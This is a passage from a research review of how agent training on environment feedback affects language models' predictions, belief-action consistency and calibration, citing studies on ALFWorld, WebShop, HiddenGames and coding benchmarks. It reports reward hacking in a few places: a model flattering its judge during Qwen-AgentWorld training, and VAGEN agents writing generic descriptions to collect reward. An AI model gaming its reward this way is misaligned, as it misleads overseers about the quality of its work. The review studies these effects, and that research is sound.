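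The training records have to cover enough kinds of behaviour. Weak agents did things that GPT-4o rarely does, and the model predicted the results of those actions less accurately. Li and colleagues retrained it for ScienceWorld on 4,000 episodes, either all from GPT-4o or split equally among four agents. For GPT-4o mini, which was not one of the four, the ratio was 0.49 after training on GPT-4o's episodes alone and 0.81 after training on the mixed set. Vafa and colleagues' results on street maps and Othello games support the same conclusion.

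Agents can also use such predictions directly. In WebShop, buying a product ends the episode, so Li and colleagues had agents use the fine-tuned model to predict whether a purchase would succeed before making it. All seven agents did better. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34% with up to four checks per episode. GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but only to 26% with up to 50.

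### Predictions inside a model's reasoning

In these experiments, researchers asked the model for predictions. A model that has learned from consequences should also have accurate expectations while working on a task, without being asked. The Qwen team (2026) looked for this in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the largest project of its kind. They collected more than 10 million records of agents using seven types of environment: command-line terminals, software projects, search engines, other software tools, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. Some records came from machines the team ran for this purpose, some from public logs, and some from the training of earlier Qwen models.

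The full training has three stages. In the first, the model learns to predict, token by token, the environment's replies and specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine. Many replies only repeat the command, so training focuses mostly on those that add new information. In the second stage, the model learns to reason before it predicts, from 7,094 examples that another model wrote and a judge selected. The third stage is reinforcement learning on single predictions. Most of the reward comes from a judge model that scores the prediction on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier replies. The rest comes from programs that check particular facts.

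During training, the model began to manipulate the judge by adding praise to its predictions, such as a note that an operation had filled in every field correctly, because this raised its score. The team countered this with the checking programs and stricter instructions to the judge. So even when the true consequence is on record, what a model learns depends on how its predictions are scored against it.

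On 2,170 new steps from real environments, the three training stages raised a 35-billion-parameter model's average score from 47.7 to 56.4 out of 100, and a 397-billion-parameter model's from 54.7 to 58.7. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 without this training. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to do the prediction task. When the Qwen team ran only the third stage, on terminal records alone, the score for predicting search results rose from 20 to 32, even though terminal records contain little about what a search engine will find. The gains appeared within the first ten training steps.

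For the test of reasoning, the team gave only the third stage of training to a 35-billion-parameter model with no earlier training in prediction. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of long command-line problems, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The team also compared each explicit prediction about the environment in the model's reasoning with what happened next. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after it.

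One task was to set up a mailing list on the mail server Postfix, which kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model reasoned that Postfix routes a message before checking whether the recipient exists, so it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. The trained model reasoned that the check comes first, so it added the address to the table of known recipients and solved the task.

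The overall figures are harder to interpret because they count only the steps where the model made an explicit prediction. Suppose the untrained model makes 100 predictions and gets 70 right. If training leads it to add 40 easy predictions, such as that listing a folder will show its files, and all 40 are right, its accuracy rises to 110 out of 140, or 79%. That would match the reported rise without any improvement on the original 100. The two models also took different actions and so faced different situations. A fairer comparison would give both models the same partial episodes and have each predict what happens next.

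### The hidden state of a Rubik's Cube

Researchers can also look for better predictions in a model's activations. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's Cubes. Each model receives only the scrambled cube and outputs a list of moves, so it has to track where the colours go after each move.

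Gupta and colleagues trained one group of models only on lists of moves that solve the cube in the fewest steps. A second group first learned to predict the colour of every square after each of a series of random moves, and a third learned both tasks together. The researchers then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the models' activations. In one experiment on the small cube, the probes were right 39% of the time for a model that had never predicted colours and 75% of the time for a model that had a modest amount of that training. Random guessing among the six colours would be right 17% of the time.

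Colour training also teaches the model to make colours easy to read from its activations, so high probe accuracy is to be expected. Intervening on the activations is a more informative test. Gupta and colleagues changed them until the probes read a different cube, which shared no good next moves with the original. Models trained to predict colours switched to a good move for the substituted cube more often than models without that training, so they evidently relied more on their internal picture of the cube when choosing a move.

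These models also gained more from later reinforcement learning, which rewarded only solved cubes. After this training, models that had learned only moves solved 16.9% of the test positions on the larger cube. Models that had first learned to predict colours solved 27.9%, and those that had learned both tasks together solved 29.6%.

Gupta and colleagues trained 41 models for each cube, varying only the amount of colour prediction. Probe accuracy before reinforcement learning correlated with the improvement from it, at 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the large one. Excluding the models with the least accurate probes left 34 and raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. There are reasons to exclude them, since the weakest models on the small cube gave reinforcement learning almost no successes to reward, and those on the large cube had the most room to improve. But for the large cube,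 the correlation is strong only when they are excluded.

The models with the most accurate probes had generally trained for longest, so the correlation also can't separate the effect of representing the cube more accurately from other benefits of more training. There was no comparison model trained on wrong colours.

Gupta and colleagues also gave the models unusually complete information. After every move, the models received the correct colour of every square, so they didn't discover any colours by turning a cube and looking. A model working in a terminal sees only what its commands print. The Othello models described earlier had even less information, only lists of moves, and still learned to track the board. Correct labels can therefore improve a model's internal picture of its environment, but a model can sometimes form one without them.

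### Better actions, unknown predictions

Most research on next-observation training aims to build agents that complete more tasks, and researchers often treat success as a sign that the agent understands its environment better. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to the training recommended under the interaction view, because their models learn from the results of their own choices.

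Training starts with a record of an expert's actions. At each point in the record, the model proposes several different actions, and the environment carries them out. On a booking site, for instance, the model might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The model first learns to predict the results of these actions and of the expert's, and then learns to imitate the expert. This is closer to trying things out than to running experiments, because the model doesn't choose its actions to answer a question.

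Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Models that first learned to predict the results of actions beat models trained only by imitation in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.9 and 18.4 points and typically by about four. For Llama 3.1 8B, success rose from 80.5% to 85.9% on ALFWorld and from 47.3% to 58.6% on WebShop. The more alternative actions the model had tried at each point, the better it tended to do.

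In a second version of the method, the model compared the results of its own action with the results of the expert's and explained why the expert's action was better. Training on these explanations brought Llama to 58.2% on WebShop. Explanations evidently helped only when the model had seen results to base them on, because success fell to 25.0%, well below plain imitation, when it wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to.

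In another comparison, Llama was trained to prefer the expert's action to its own, using the same alternative actions but not their results. Its success rate on WebShop was 53.1%, compared with 58.6% when it was trained to predict results. This too suggests that the results mattered, although the preference training was unstable and the 53.1% comes from before it broke down. But all these figures are success rates, which don't show whether the models became better at predicting or whether false results would have helped just as much.

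*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can improve without training on real consequences. The model issues a command to a tool, then writes the tool's reply itself and continues. At the end, a judge or a checking program scores whether the imagined episode completed the task. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer service tasks for shops, phone companies and airlines, this training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 30.0% to 36.7%, compared with 31.2% for standard reinforcement learning.

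This training never compares an imagined reply with a real one, so a model could earn the reward by imagining tools that always work. The model's imagined episodes did become more useful. Rehearsing each τ²-Bench task twice before attempting it raised the average score from 31.4% to 38.0% when the trained model did the rehearsing, but only to 32.2% when the original model did. Useful rehearsals needn't be accurate, though, and Xu and colleagues warn that a rehearsed reply is a prediction, not a verified fact. A 4-billion-parameter version also got worse at one set of long tool-use tasks, with its score falling from 37% to 30%.

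### An audit with false observations and coin flips

Researchers need to compare training on true consequences with training on false ones to find out whether the true ones are responsible for an improvement. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 recorded steps that other models had taken in ALFWorld, and separately on 20,000 from ScienceWorld. For each step, the model wrote eight predictions, and training made the ones with higher rewards more likely.

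The training had three versions:

- With true observations, a prediction earned 1 if its meaning was close enough to what the environment had returned, and 0 otherwise.
- With mismatched observations, the scoring was the same, but the target came from a different step. A prediction about opening a drawer might earn its reward by resembling the result of walking to a sink.
- With coin-flip rewards, each prediction earned 1 or 0 at random, whatever it said.

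Che and colleagues then tested the models on 1,200 new steps from each environment. A judge model marked a prediction correct if it got the effect of the action right, such as whether the drawer opened. It ignored the wording and any details that nobody could have foreseen, such as what was in the drawer. They also had each model attempt every task 64 times:

| Training | ALFWorld: correct predictions | ALFWorld: success per attempt | ScienceWorld: correct predictions | ScienceWorld: success per attempt |
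|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 36.67% | 0.73% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 71.67% | 1.65% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 10.08% | 1.14% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% | 33.92% | 1.25% |

The ScienceWorld predictions are the best evidence that training on true consequences can correct a model's expectations. Training on true observations nearly doubled the share of correct predictions, while training on coin flips slightly lowered it. Both versions used the same model, prompts and number of training steps, so the difference must come from the reward. Training on mismatched observations lowered accuracy to 10%, so training that misreports what happened can make a model's predictions much worse.

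On ALFWorld, training on true observations raised accuracy by 11 points, while training on coin flips raised it by 7. Coin flips contain no information about how the game works, so some of the untrained model's mistakes were probably due to how it approached the prediction task, and practice alone may have reduced them. Without the coin-flip comparison, the whole 11-point gain would have looked like knowledge of the game.

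Task success did not track prediction accuracy. The model trained on mismatched observations got barely a quarter of its ALFWorld predictions right, far fewer than the untrained model, but succeeded three times as often. Training on coin flips improved success almost three-quarters as much as training on true observations. True observations gave a modest advantage on a single attempt, but this disappeared over repeated attempts. Within 64 attempts, the model trained on true observations solved 84% of tasks at least once, compared with 83% for mismatched observations, 87% for coin flips and 56% for the untrained model.

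In that test, the game gave the model a list of allowed actions at each step. When the model had to write its own commands instead, the model trained on true observations had the lowest success rate of the three trained models, at 9.0% per attempt, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for coin flips. The untrained model hardly ever succeeded.

Che and colleagues found that all three kinds of training changed the model's behaviour in several of the same ways. When given the list of available actions, the untrained model spent 25% of its steps going round in circles, while the trained models spent only 2–3%. The trained models also issued far fewer commands that the game couldn't carry out, and more often considered an action and then replaced it with a better one. These habits help an agent whether or not it knows what its actions will do.

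Training on false observations did affect what the models expected. At 710 points in ALFWorld episodes, Che and colleagues measured the ratio of the probability each model gave to the true next observation to the probability it gave to a false one. This ratio was typically about 10,000 times higher in the model trained on true observations than in the one trained on false observations. But after reasoning about what to do, the two models tended to choose similar actions.

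In one episode, the model trained on mismatched observations was standing at an open microwave with an apple it had to heat. It wrote that the microwave wouldn't work and considered the stove, but then successfully heated the apple in the microwave. So a model can state a false prediction and still act correctly. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it covers only highly competent agents and the world model that can be inferred from their choices.

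The audit used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and success on ScienceWorld was so rare that the differences in those results mean little. The model also learned from other models' actions, so the results can't show whether it would have learned more from its own.

### True observations during reinforcement learning

Another comparison of true and false observations came out differently. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, trained models to complete tasks by reinforcement learning, and at the same time to predict the results of the actions they had just taken. As controls, they shuffled the results among the actions or replaced them with random tokens. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs:

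| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With true results | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With shuffled results | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

In Lu and colleagues' comparison, most of the benefit depended on matching each action with its true result. One likely reason for the difference from Che and colleagues' audit is that Lu and colleagues were already rewarding success. Models that learn from success and failure already stop going in circles and issuing invalid commands, so practice at predicting results adds less unless those results are true. Che and colleagues never rewarded success, so any kind of training could still improve these habits. Another difference is that Lu and colleagues' models learned from their own actions. Nobody has yet varied the reward and the source of the actions separately, so the disagreement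 doesn't show that true results were useful because the models learned from their own actions.

The results also depended on the loss used to train the predictions. With the usual loss from text pretraining, success fell to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, slightly worse than with no prediction. Lu and colleagues attribute this to details that no model could predict, such as product codes. If a model gives the true next token a probability of p, the usual loss pushes that token up with a strength of 1 − p, which is greatest for the least predictable tokens. Their loss uses a strength of p(1 − p) instead, which reduces the push from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a product code with a probability of 0.01.

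Their loss also ignores any token that already has a probability above 0.2, to stop the model memorising details. This may help an agent act, but it loses the property that makes text pretraining good for calibration. Suppose a door is locked 70% of the time. With the new loss, a model choosing between "locked" and "unlocked" receives no correction while both have a probability above 0.2, so it could settle on 0.3 for "locked" as easily as 0.7.

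## Do trained agents act on the beliefs they state?

In Che and colleagues' audit, a model wrote that a microwave wouldn't work and then heated an apple in it. Agents also sometimes state a correct belief and then act against it, much as Pal and colleagues' models bet against their own probabilities.

A model can act against a belief it has stated because it writes the belief and the action as separate tokens. The belief is already in the context when the model chooses an action, so it can influence the choice, but nothing makes the two agree. An outcome reward doesn't measure whether they agree either, and it is the same for a lucky guess as for a justified answer.

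### Knowing the rule but not following it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this mismatch in a game with several buttons that give random rewards. A standard strategy is to press the button with the highest score, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has rarely tried. An untried button has an infinite score, so the player tries every button at least once.

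Gemma 2 27B was prompted to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, it chose the button with the highest score only 21% of the time, and chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction). In one example, the model wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later, then pressed the green button again.

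Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions by reinforcement learning on the payouts. The share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and both models lost less money through bad choices. They conclude that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But they measured that gap in the untrained 27B model, so the smaller models may have learned to press new buttons without following their own calculations any more closely.

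A mismatch between belief and action could also mean that researchers have misread the model's belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) addresses this by comparing what models earned with what they would have earned by choosing the best response to their own beliefs. The models earned less, whether the researchers read those beliefs from activations or from the models' own words.

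### Four cups and a guess

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents specifically to stop guessing. In one task, a red cylinder sits under one of four cups. The agent can lift one cup at a time, and it names a cup when it is ready to answer. Before each action, it writes a belief line, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4".

Suppose the agent has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3. Each cup started with a probability of 1/4, so cups 2 and 4 now have a probability of

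0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5

each. The answer "cup 4" is therefore a guess, even when it is right. Lifting cup 2 would settle the question, because the cylinder is either there or under cup 4.

The simulator has a full list of the places where the cylinder could be, and it knows what each lift would reveal. It can compute the exact posterior after every step by crossing out the places that the agent's observations rule out. A program called the teacher then uses this posterior to compare the possible actions. It values an answer at the logarithm of its chance of being right, which is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for cup 4. Lifting another cup allows a certain answer one turn later, worth ln 1 = 0 minus a small charge for the delay. The teacher converts these values into a probability of taking each action, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of that probability. For comparison, Sin and colleagues also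 show what an outcome reward would pay, and how a judge that knows where the cylinder is would score the belief line:

| Belief line and action | Reward from the posterior | Outcome reward | Judge's score for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cups 2, 4", lifts cup 2 | 0.00 | Comes later | 1/2 |
| "Cups 2, 4", answers cup 4 | −7.42 | 1 or 0 | 1/2 |
| "Cup 4", answers cup 4 | −7.42 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

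The −7.42 means the teacher would give this answer with a probability of about 0.0006. The penalty is the same whether or not the cylinder is under cup 4. But the judge gives full marks to the belief "cup 4" if it happens to be true, and only half marks to the belief that fits the evidence.

Sin and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, but in its main version the reward depends only on the agent's action, not on what it writes in its belief line. Training then makes everything in a high-scoring turn more likely, including the belief line.

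An outcome reward also favours lifting another cup on average, because lifting leads to certainty while a guess is right half the time. But the reward arrives only at the end of the episode, so a mistake at the end of a careful search counts against every step. Training also compares attempts in groups, and the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. In Sin and colleagues' experiments, between 19% and 53% of groups still gave no signal after 50 updates. More training might have helped, so their results don't show that an outcome reward could never teach an agent to wait.

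### More evidence behind each answer

Sin and colleagues trained three small open models that take images as well as text: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The training used HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes the cups, Minesweeper and a maze with locked doors. They tested the models on new games from this set and on two benchmarks that the models had never seen. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture and has to identify what it shows. In RoboQuest, a simulated robot searches, inspects and tests objects in kitchens. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over the three models:

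| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 17% | 35% |
| None, but the model states its beliefs | 29% | 21% | 38% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO algorithm) | 27% | 15% | 32% |
| Outcome reward (PPO algorithm) | 24% | 13% | 24% |
| Outcome reward and a judge's score for beliefs | 31% | 20% | 49% |
| Reward from the posterior | 39% | 30% | 59% |

The reward from the posterior raised accuracy by 17 points on average, and by at least 8 points for every model on every benchmark. With the outcome reward alone, average accuracy fell by 1 point under one algorithm and 5 under the other.

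The trained agents also had sufficient evidence for their answers more often. Sin and colleagues count the evidence as sufficient when the most likely answer has a posterior probability of at least 0.95 or, in RoboQuest, when the agent has met every evidence requirement. After training, the share of episodes in which agents answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% in HiddenGames, from 0.4% to 12% in Pro-Worlds and from 36% to 74% in RoboQuest.

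The most direct measure of whether agents act against their beliefs is how often they answer when the evidence is insufficient and their own belief line still names several answers. Untrained models that wrote belief lines answered on 3–68% of these turns, depending on the model and benchmark, although their instructions said to wait. Trained models answered on 0.1–2.2%. Reminding untrained agents to check their evidence did not substitute for training. When the software did this before accepting their first answer, accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest but changed by less than 2 points on the other two benchmarks.

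On the three tabletop HiddenGames tasks, including the cups task, trained agents answered on about 79% of the turns where their belief line named a single answer. So they hadn't simply learned to wait, and whether they answered depended strongly on what they had written.

The interaction view predicted that statements and actions would agree better, but didn't explain why this would happen when training rewards only the actions. These results suggest an explanation. When the evidence leaves several answers open, the belief line usually lists several too, so penalizing the agent for answering too early also teaches it not to answer after writing a line that lists several answers.

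But all the trained agents interacted with the same games, and the outcome reward didn't produce similar gains in accuracy, which favours the reward view. However, the agents trained on the outcome reward alone didn't write belief lines, so nobody knows whether their actions came to fit their beliefs better.

### Beliefs and steps that did not improve

Training improved the agents' use of their beliefs much more than the beliefs themselves. A belief line is exact if it names all the answers that the evidence still allows and no others. These are the shares of turns with an exact line, before and after training:

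| Model | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48% → 60% | 82% → 75% | 84% → 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47% → 41% | 77% → 69% | 72% → 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48% → 46% | 76% → 71% | 74% → 86% |

The largest improvement on HiddenGames came from a drop in the number of belief lines the software couldn't read. The RoboQuest figures are less certain because that benchmark has no exact posterior and other language models judged the belief lines.

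Trained agents had more exact beliefs in one comparison, which covered only situations that all the agents reached and where several answers were still possible. But an agent that simply tended to leave answers on its list would also do better in these situations. It would do worse once the evidence pointed to a single answer, and the trained agents did list several answers more often at that stage.

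In tabletop episodes that ended with a single answer in the belief line, that answer was correct only 57% of the time, or 70% when the evidence was sufficient. Sufficient evidence leaves almost no doubt in these simulations, so most of the errors in those cases must come from misreading it. When an agent acts on its beliefs, these misreadings become wrong answers. The share of all episodes that ended in a wrong answer despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% to 10–15%, partly because more episodes reached that point.

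Sin and colleagues separated the gain in accuracy into the part due to answering with more evidence and the part due to changes in accuracy at the same level of evidence. These were +26.7 and −8.5 points on HiddenGames, +15.8 and −2.8 on Pro-Worlds, and +31.8 and +0.3 on RoboQuest.

Training didn't make the agents better at choosing what to look at either. In the same HiddenGames situations, an untrained agent's first step raised the posterior probability of the correct answer by 15.6 points, and a trained agent's raised it by 14.8. The reward did little to encourage better choices. In Minesweeper and the maze, a useless step scored only about 0.2 to 0.5 below the best one, while answering too early lowered the score by several points. The trained agents therefore took more steps of about the same quality.

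In another version of the training, Sin and colleagues also rewarded the agent for writing an exact belief line. On HiddenGames, two of the three models wrote exact lines more often, but accuracy didn't rise for any of them. Qwen3-VL-4B's actions now almost always matched its stated beliefs, but it still answered too soon. It answered on 98% of the turns where its line correctly named the only remaining answer, and on 95% of those where the line named one answer too early. When the reward depended on the belief line alone, accuracy on HiddenGames was no better than before training, and accuracy on RoboQuest fell from 34% to 20%.

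Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a similar pattern without any training. They had the open model gpt-oss-20b fetch a key and open a door on a small grid. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its past moves which positions it preferred. They then used both estimates to calculate how much value each move lost compared with the best move. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it could reason first. However, the probes found its exact position only 13% of the time after reasoning, compared with 35% before. The measure is rough because the estimated preferences predicted fewer than half of the model's moves in new positions.

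Okcu and colleagues also copied the model's reasoning from one decision into another, and its move tended to follow the copied text, so what a model writes can influence what it does. Editing the belief lines of Sin and colleagues' agents in the same way would show whether those lines cause the agents' decisions or only accompany them.

### Other ways to connect belief and action

Training can also require an agent to state its beliefs and then reward it for success. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on five visual tasks, including grid puzzles, finding objects in 3D rooms and controlling a robot arm. Training raised the overall score from 0.21 to 0.28 when the agent acted without reasoning, to 0.67 when it reasoned freely, and to 0.76 when it had to describe the current state and predict the next one. Describing only the current state gave 0.56, which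 was worse than free reasoning.

Wang and colleagues then added a reward for accurate descriptions and predictions, scored by a language model that was given the true state. Together with a change in how training assigned credit to each turn, this raised the score to 0.82. Scoring against the true state is less of a problem here than with the cups. In the grid puzzles, for example, the picture shows the whole board, so the evidence supports the true description. But some agents learned to earn the reward with generic descriptions that contained little information about the situation. The scores measure success at the tasks, so they don't show how often the agents acted on what they wrote.

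*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent little to act on besides its stated beliefs. One model reads each new observation and updates a list of claims, such as where a door leads. Each claim has one of seven labels, ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model chooses the action based on the goal, the list and the latest observation. It doesn't see the earlier history, so any information it needs from that history has to be in the stated beliefs.

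Singh and colleagues trained both models on text adventures. They rewarded the first for completing the task and for claims that matched the true state, and the second only for completing the task. With Qwen2.5-3B, the pair completed 73% of tasks on average, compared with 58% for a single model trained to act directly. With Qwen3-4B, the pair completed 79% and the single model 74%. Reducing the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered the pair's averages to 68% with Qwen2.5-3B and 65% with Qwen3-4B, which suggests that the second model was using the degrees of certainty. Training only the second model lowered them further, to 51% and 57%. Training the beliefs mattered a great deal in this design, unlike in Sin and colleagues' experiments.

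Even so, the stated beliefs were poorly calibrated. Their Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps of an episode. This is still worse than the chance level of 0.25, which an agent would score by giving every claim a 50% probability, although Singh and colleagues describe it as well below that level. The poor calibration may be partly due to how words were converted into numbers. "Unknown" was counted as a probability of 0, so a true claim with that label got the worst possible score even though the agent had only said that it didn't know.

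### Beyond a short list of answers

Sin and colleagues' reward requires a simulator that can list every possible answer and calculate how likely each observation would be if that answer were true. The list can be long, as with the 1,947,792 possible layouts of a 36-square Minesweeper board with six mines. But nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a large program, or say exactly how likely each error message would be in each case. The belief lines also only list possibilities, so they can't express that one is twice as likely as another.

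An agent doesn't need an exact posterior after training, though. The trained agents improved by 14 to 33 points on RoboQuest, which doesn't have one. This is the best evidence that the habit of waiting can carry over to less artificial tasks. But waiting helps only when further steps reveal something. The trained agents didn't improve on Minesweeper or the maze, where a typical step added very little evidence. They also failed to give any answer in 19% of HiddenGames episodes, up from 7%, nearly all of them in Minesweeper.

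Larger models also struggle to turn correct beliefs into good decisions. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 managed the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each week, the model read noisy reports, wrote down what it thought was happening and placed an order. On the scoring scale, 0 matches a simple ordering rule that ignores all signs of trouble, and 1 matches a program that applies Bayes' rule to the same reports, with the advantage of knowing the simulation's exact probabilities.

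Each of the four models named 84–88% of the hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, usually within a week. But their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62, and two did worse than the simple rule. Those two named problems slightly faster than the others and were the least likely to run out of stock in weeks when they had correctly diagnosed a problem. They seem to have lost money by paying more for protection than it was worth.

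These models weren't necessarily ignoring their beliefs. In the cups task, the right belief nearly determines the next action, but a manager who correctly believes that a port is congested still has to decide how much to order, from whom and by which route. Using a reward to teach an agent when to stop gathering evidence would not teach it how to make those decisions.

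## Does calibration improve after training with tools and environments?

Even before a model uses any tools, its measured calibration can depend on how confidence is defined. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among repeated answers, and found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Damani and colleagues used the number the model stated, and measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53 for a base model. A model that answers "Lyon" in 60 of 100 samples, and states 95% confidence each time, could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Pretraining probably gives a model little practice at stating its confidence, because few documents put a percentage on the writer's own answer and then reveal whether it was right.

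Most research on agents trained with tools measures calibration using the confidence that models state, so it does not show whether this training preserves the calibration that base models have across repeated answers.

### Surer of wrong answers

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model: answering from memory, using a tool when prompted to, and using the tool after reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for maths problems. Neither the search training nor the code training rewarded accurate confidence.

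The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions, with its accuracy on the whole set in brackets:

| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ), search | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
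| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes with an error message, a sign that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns results, even when they don't answer the question, and the model may treat a page that shares words with the question as support for its answer.

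A model can become surer of its wrong answers and still be better calibrated overall. On NQ, the model without a tool was right 15.5% of the time. If it was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by roughly 0.88 − 0.16 = 0.72. The agent trained with search had an ECE of 0.53. It was surer of its wrong answers but gave fewer of them, so calibration probably improved. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives 0.67 without a tool, compared with a measured 0.70 after training, so calibration didn't improve there.

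The explanation based on feedback is plausible, but the model always used search for factual questions and code for maths, so the difference could come from the subject instead. The model's confidence in wrong maths answers also started at about 0.97, which left little room for it to rise. This limit can't fully explain the difference, because the model was more confident in its wrong maths answers than in its wrong factual ones before training, but less confident in them afterwards.

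Between a third and three-quarters of each change appeared when the model had access to the tool, before any training with it. In maths, the model's accuracy also fell at that stage, so it may have become less confident because it had trouble using the interpreter.

Calibration improved when Xuan and colleagues moved the search-trained agent from a stored 2018 copy of Wikipedia to a live web search service, which they describe as noisier. On a set of short factual questions, its accuracy rose from 35% to 76% and its ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.21. This fits poorly with the idea that noisy search results explain the agent's poor calibration. Finding the right page evidently mattered more for calibration than avoiding irrelevant ones.

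A better test would use both tools on the same questions. For example, an agent could count the countries with more than 50 million people either by reading web pages or by writing a database query, which returns an error if it is badly formed.

### Answering without enough evidence

An agent can also show confidence by deciding to stop searching and answer. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this in over 28,000 question-answering episodes. A language model judged whether the search results at each step were clear and contained enough information to answer. By this measure, a perfectly calibrated agent answers as soon as the results meet both conditions, and not before.

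They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four agents that other researchers had trained to search by reinforcement learning:

| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but gave no answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

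Unlike ECE, this calibration error measures how far the agent's rate of answering is from the ideal of 0% with poor evidence and 100% with good evidence, weighted by how often each situation arises.

The drop from 63.1% to 35.3% could reflect better search as well as better judgement, because an agent that finds good evidence more often has fewer chances to answer without it. The trained agents also answered less often at every level of evidence, even when it was good, which suggests some general reluctance to answer. These two effects may be why the overall calibration error hardly changed.

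The trained agents were no better than the untrained model at reasoning from what they found. Shao and colleagues checked how many of each agent's reasoning steps were supported by its search results. The untrained model, with examples in its prompt, had support for 27% of its steps, more than any of the four trained agents. When agents wrote answers from evidence that other agents had collected, the untrained model improved the results the most. Training therefore seems to have taught the agents more about finding evidence than about using it.

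Search-R1, one of the four agents, was trained with the same method that Xuan and colleagues used for search. In their experiment, the method made a 3-billion-parameter model more confident in its wrong answers. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, Search-R1 was among the agents least likely to answer without good evidence. The two studies used different models and questions, but their results are compatible, because an agent could learn to search for longer before answering and still give 95% confidence with every answer.

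### Coding agents that expect to succeed

Larger models that work as coding agents are overconfident too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They then had separate runs of the same model estimate the chance of success at different stages. Some of these runs saw only the task, some saw a partly completed attempt, and some reviewed the finished code. These are the average estimates:

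| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Reviewing the finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Reviewing it with instructions to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
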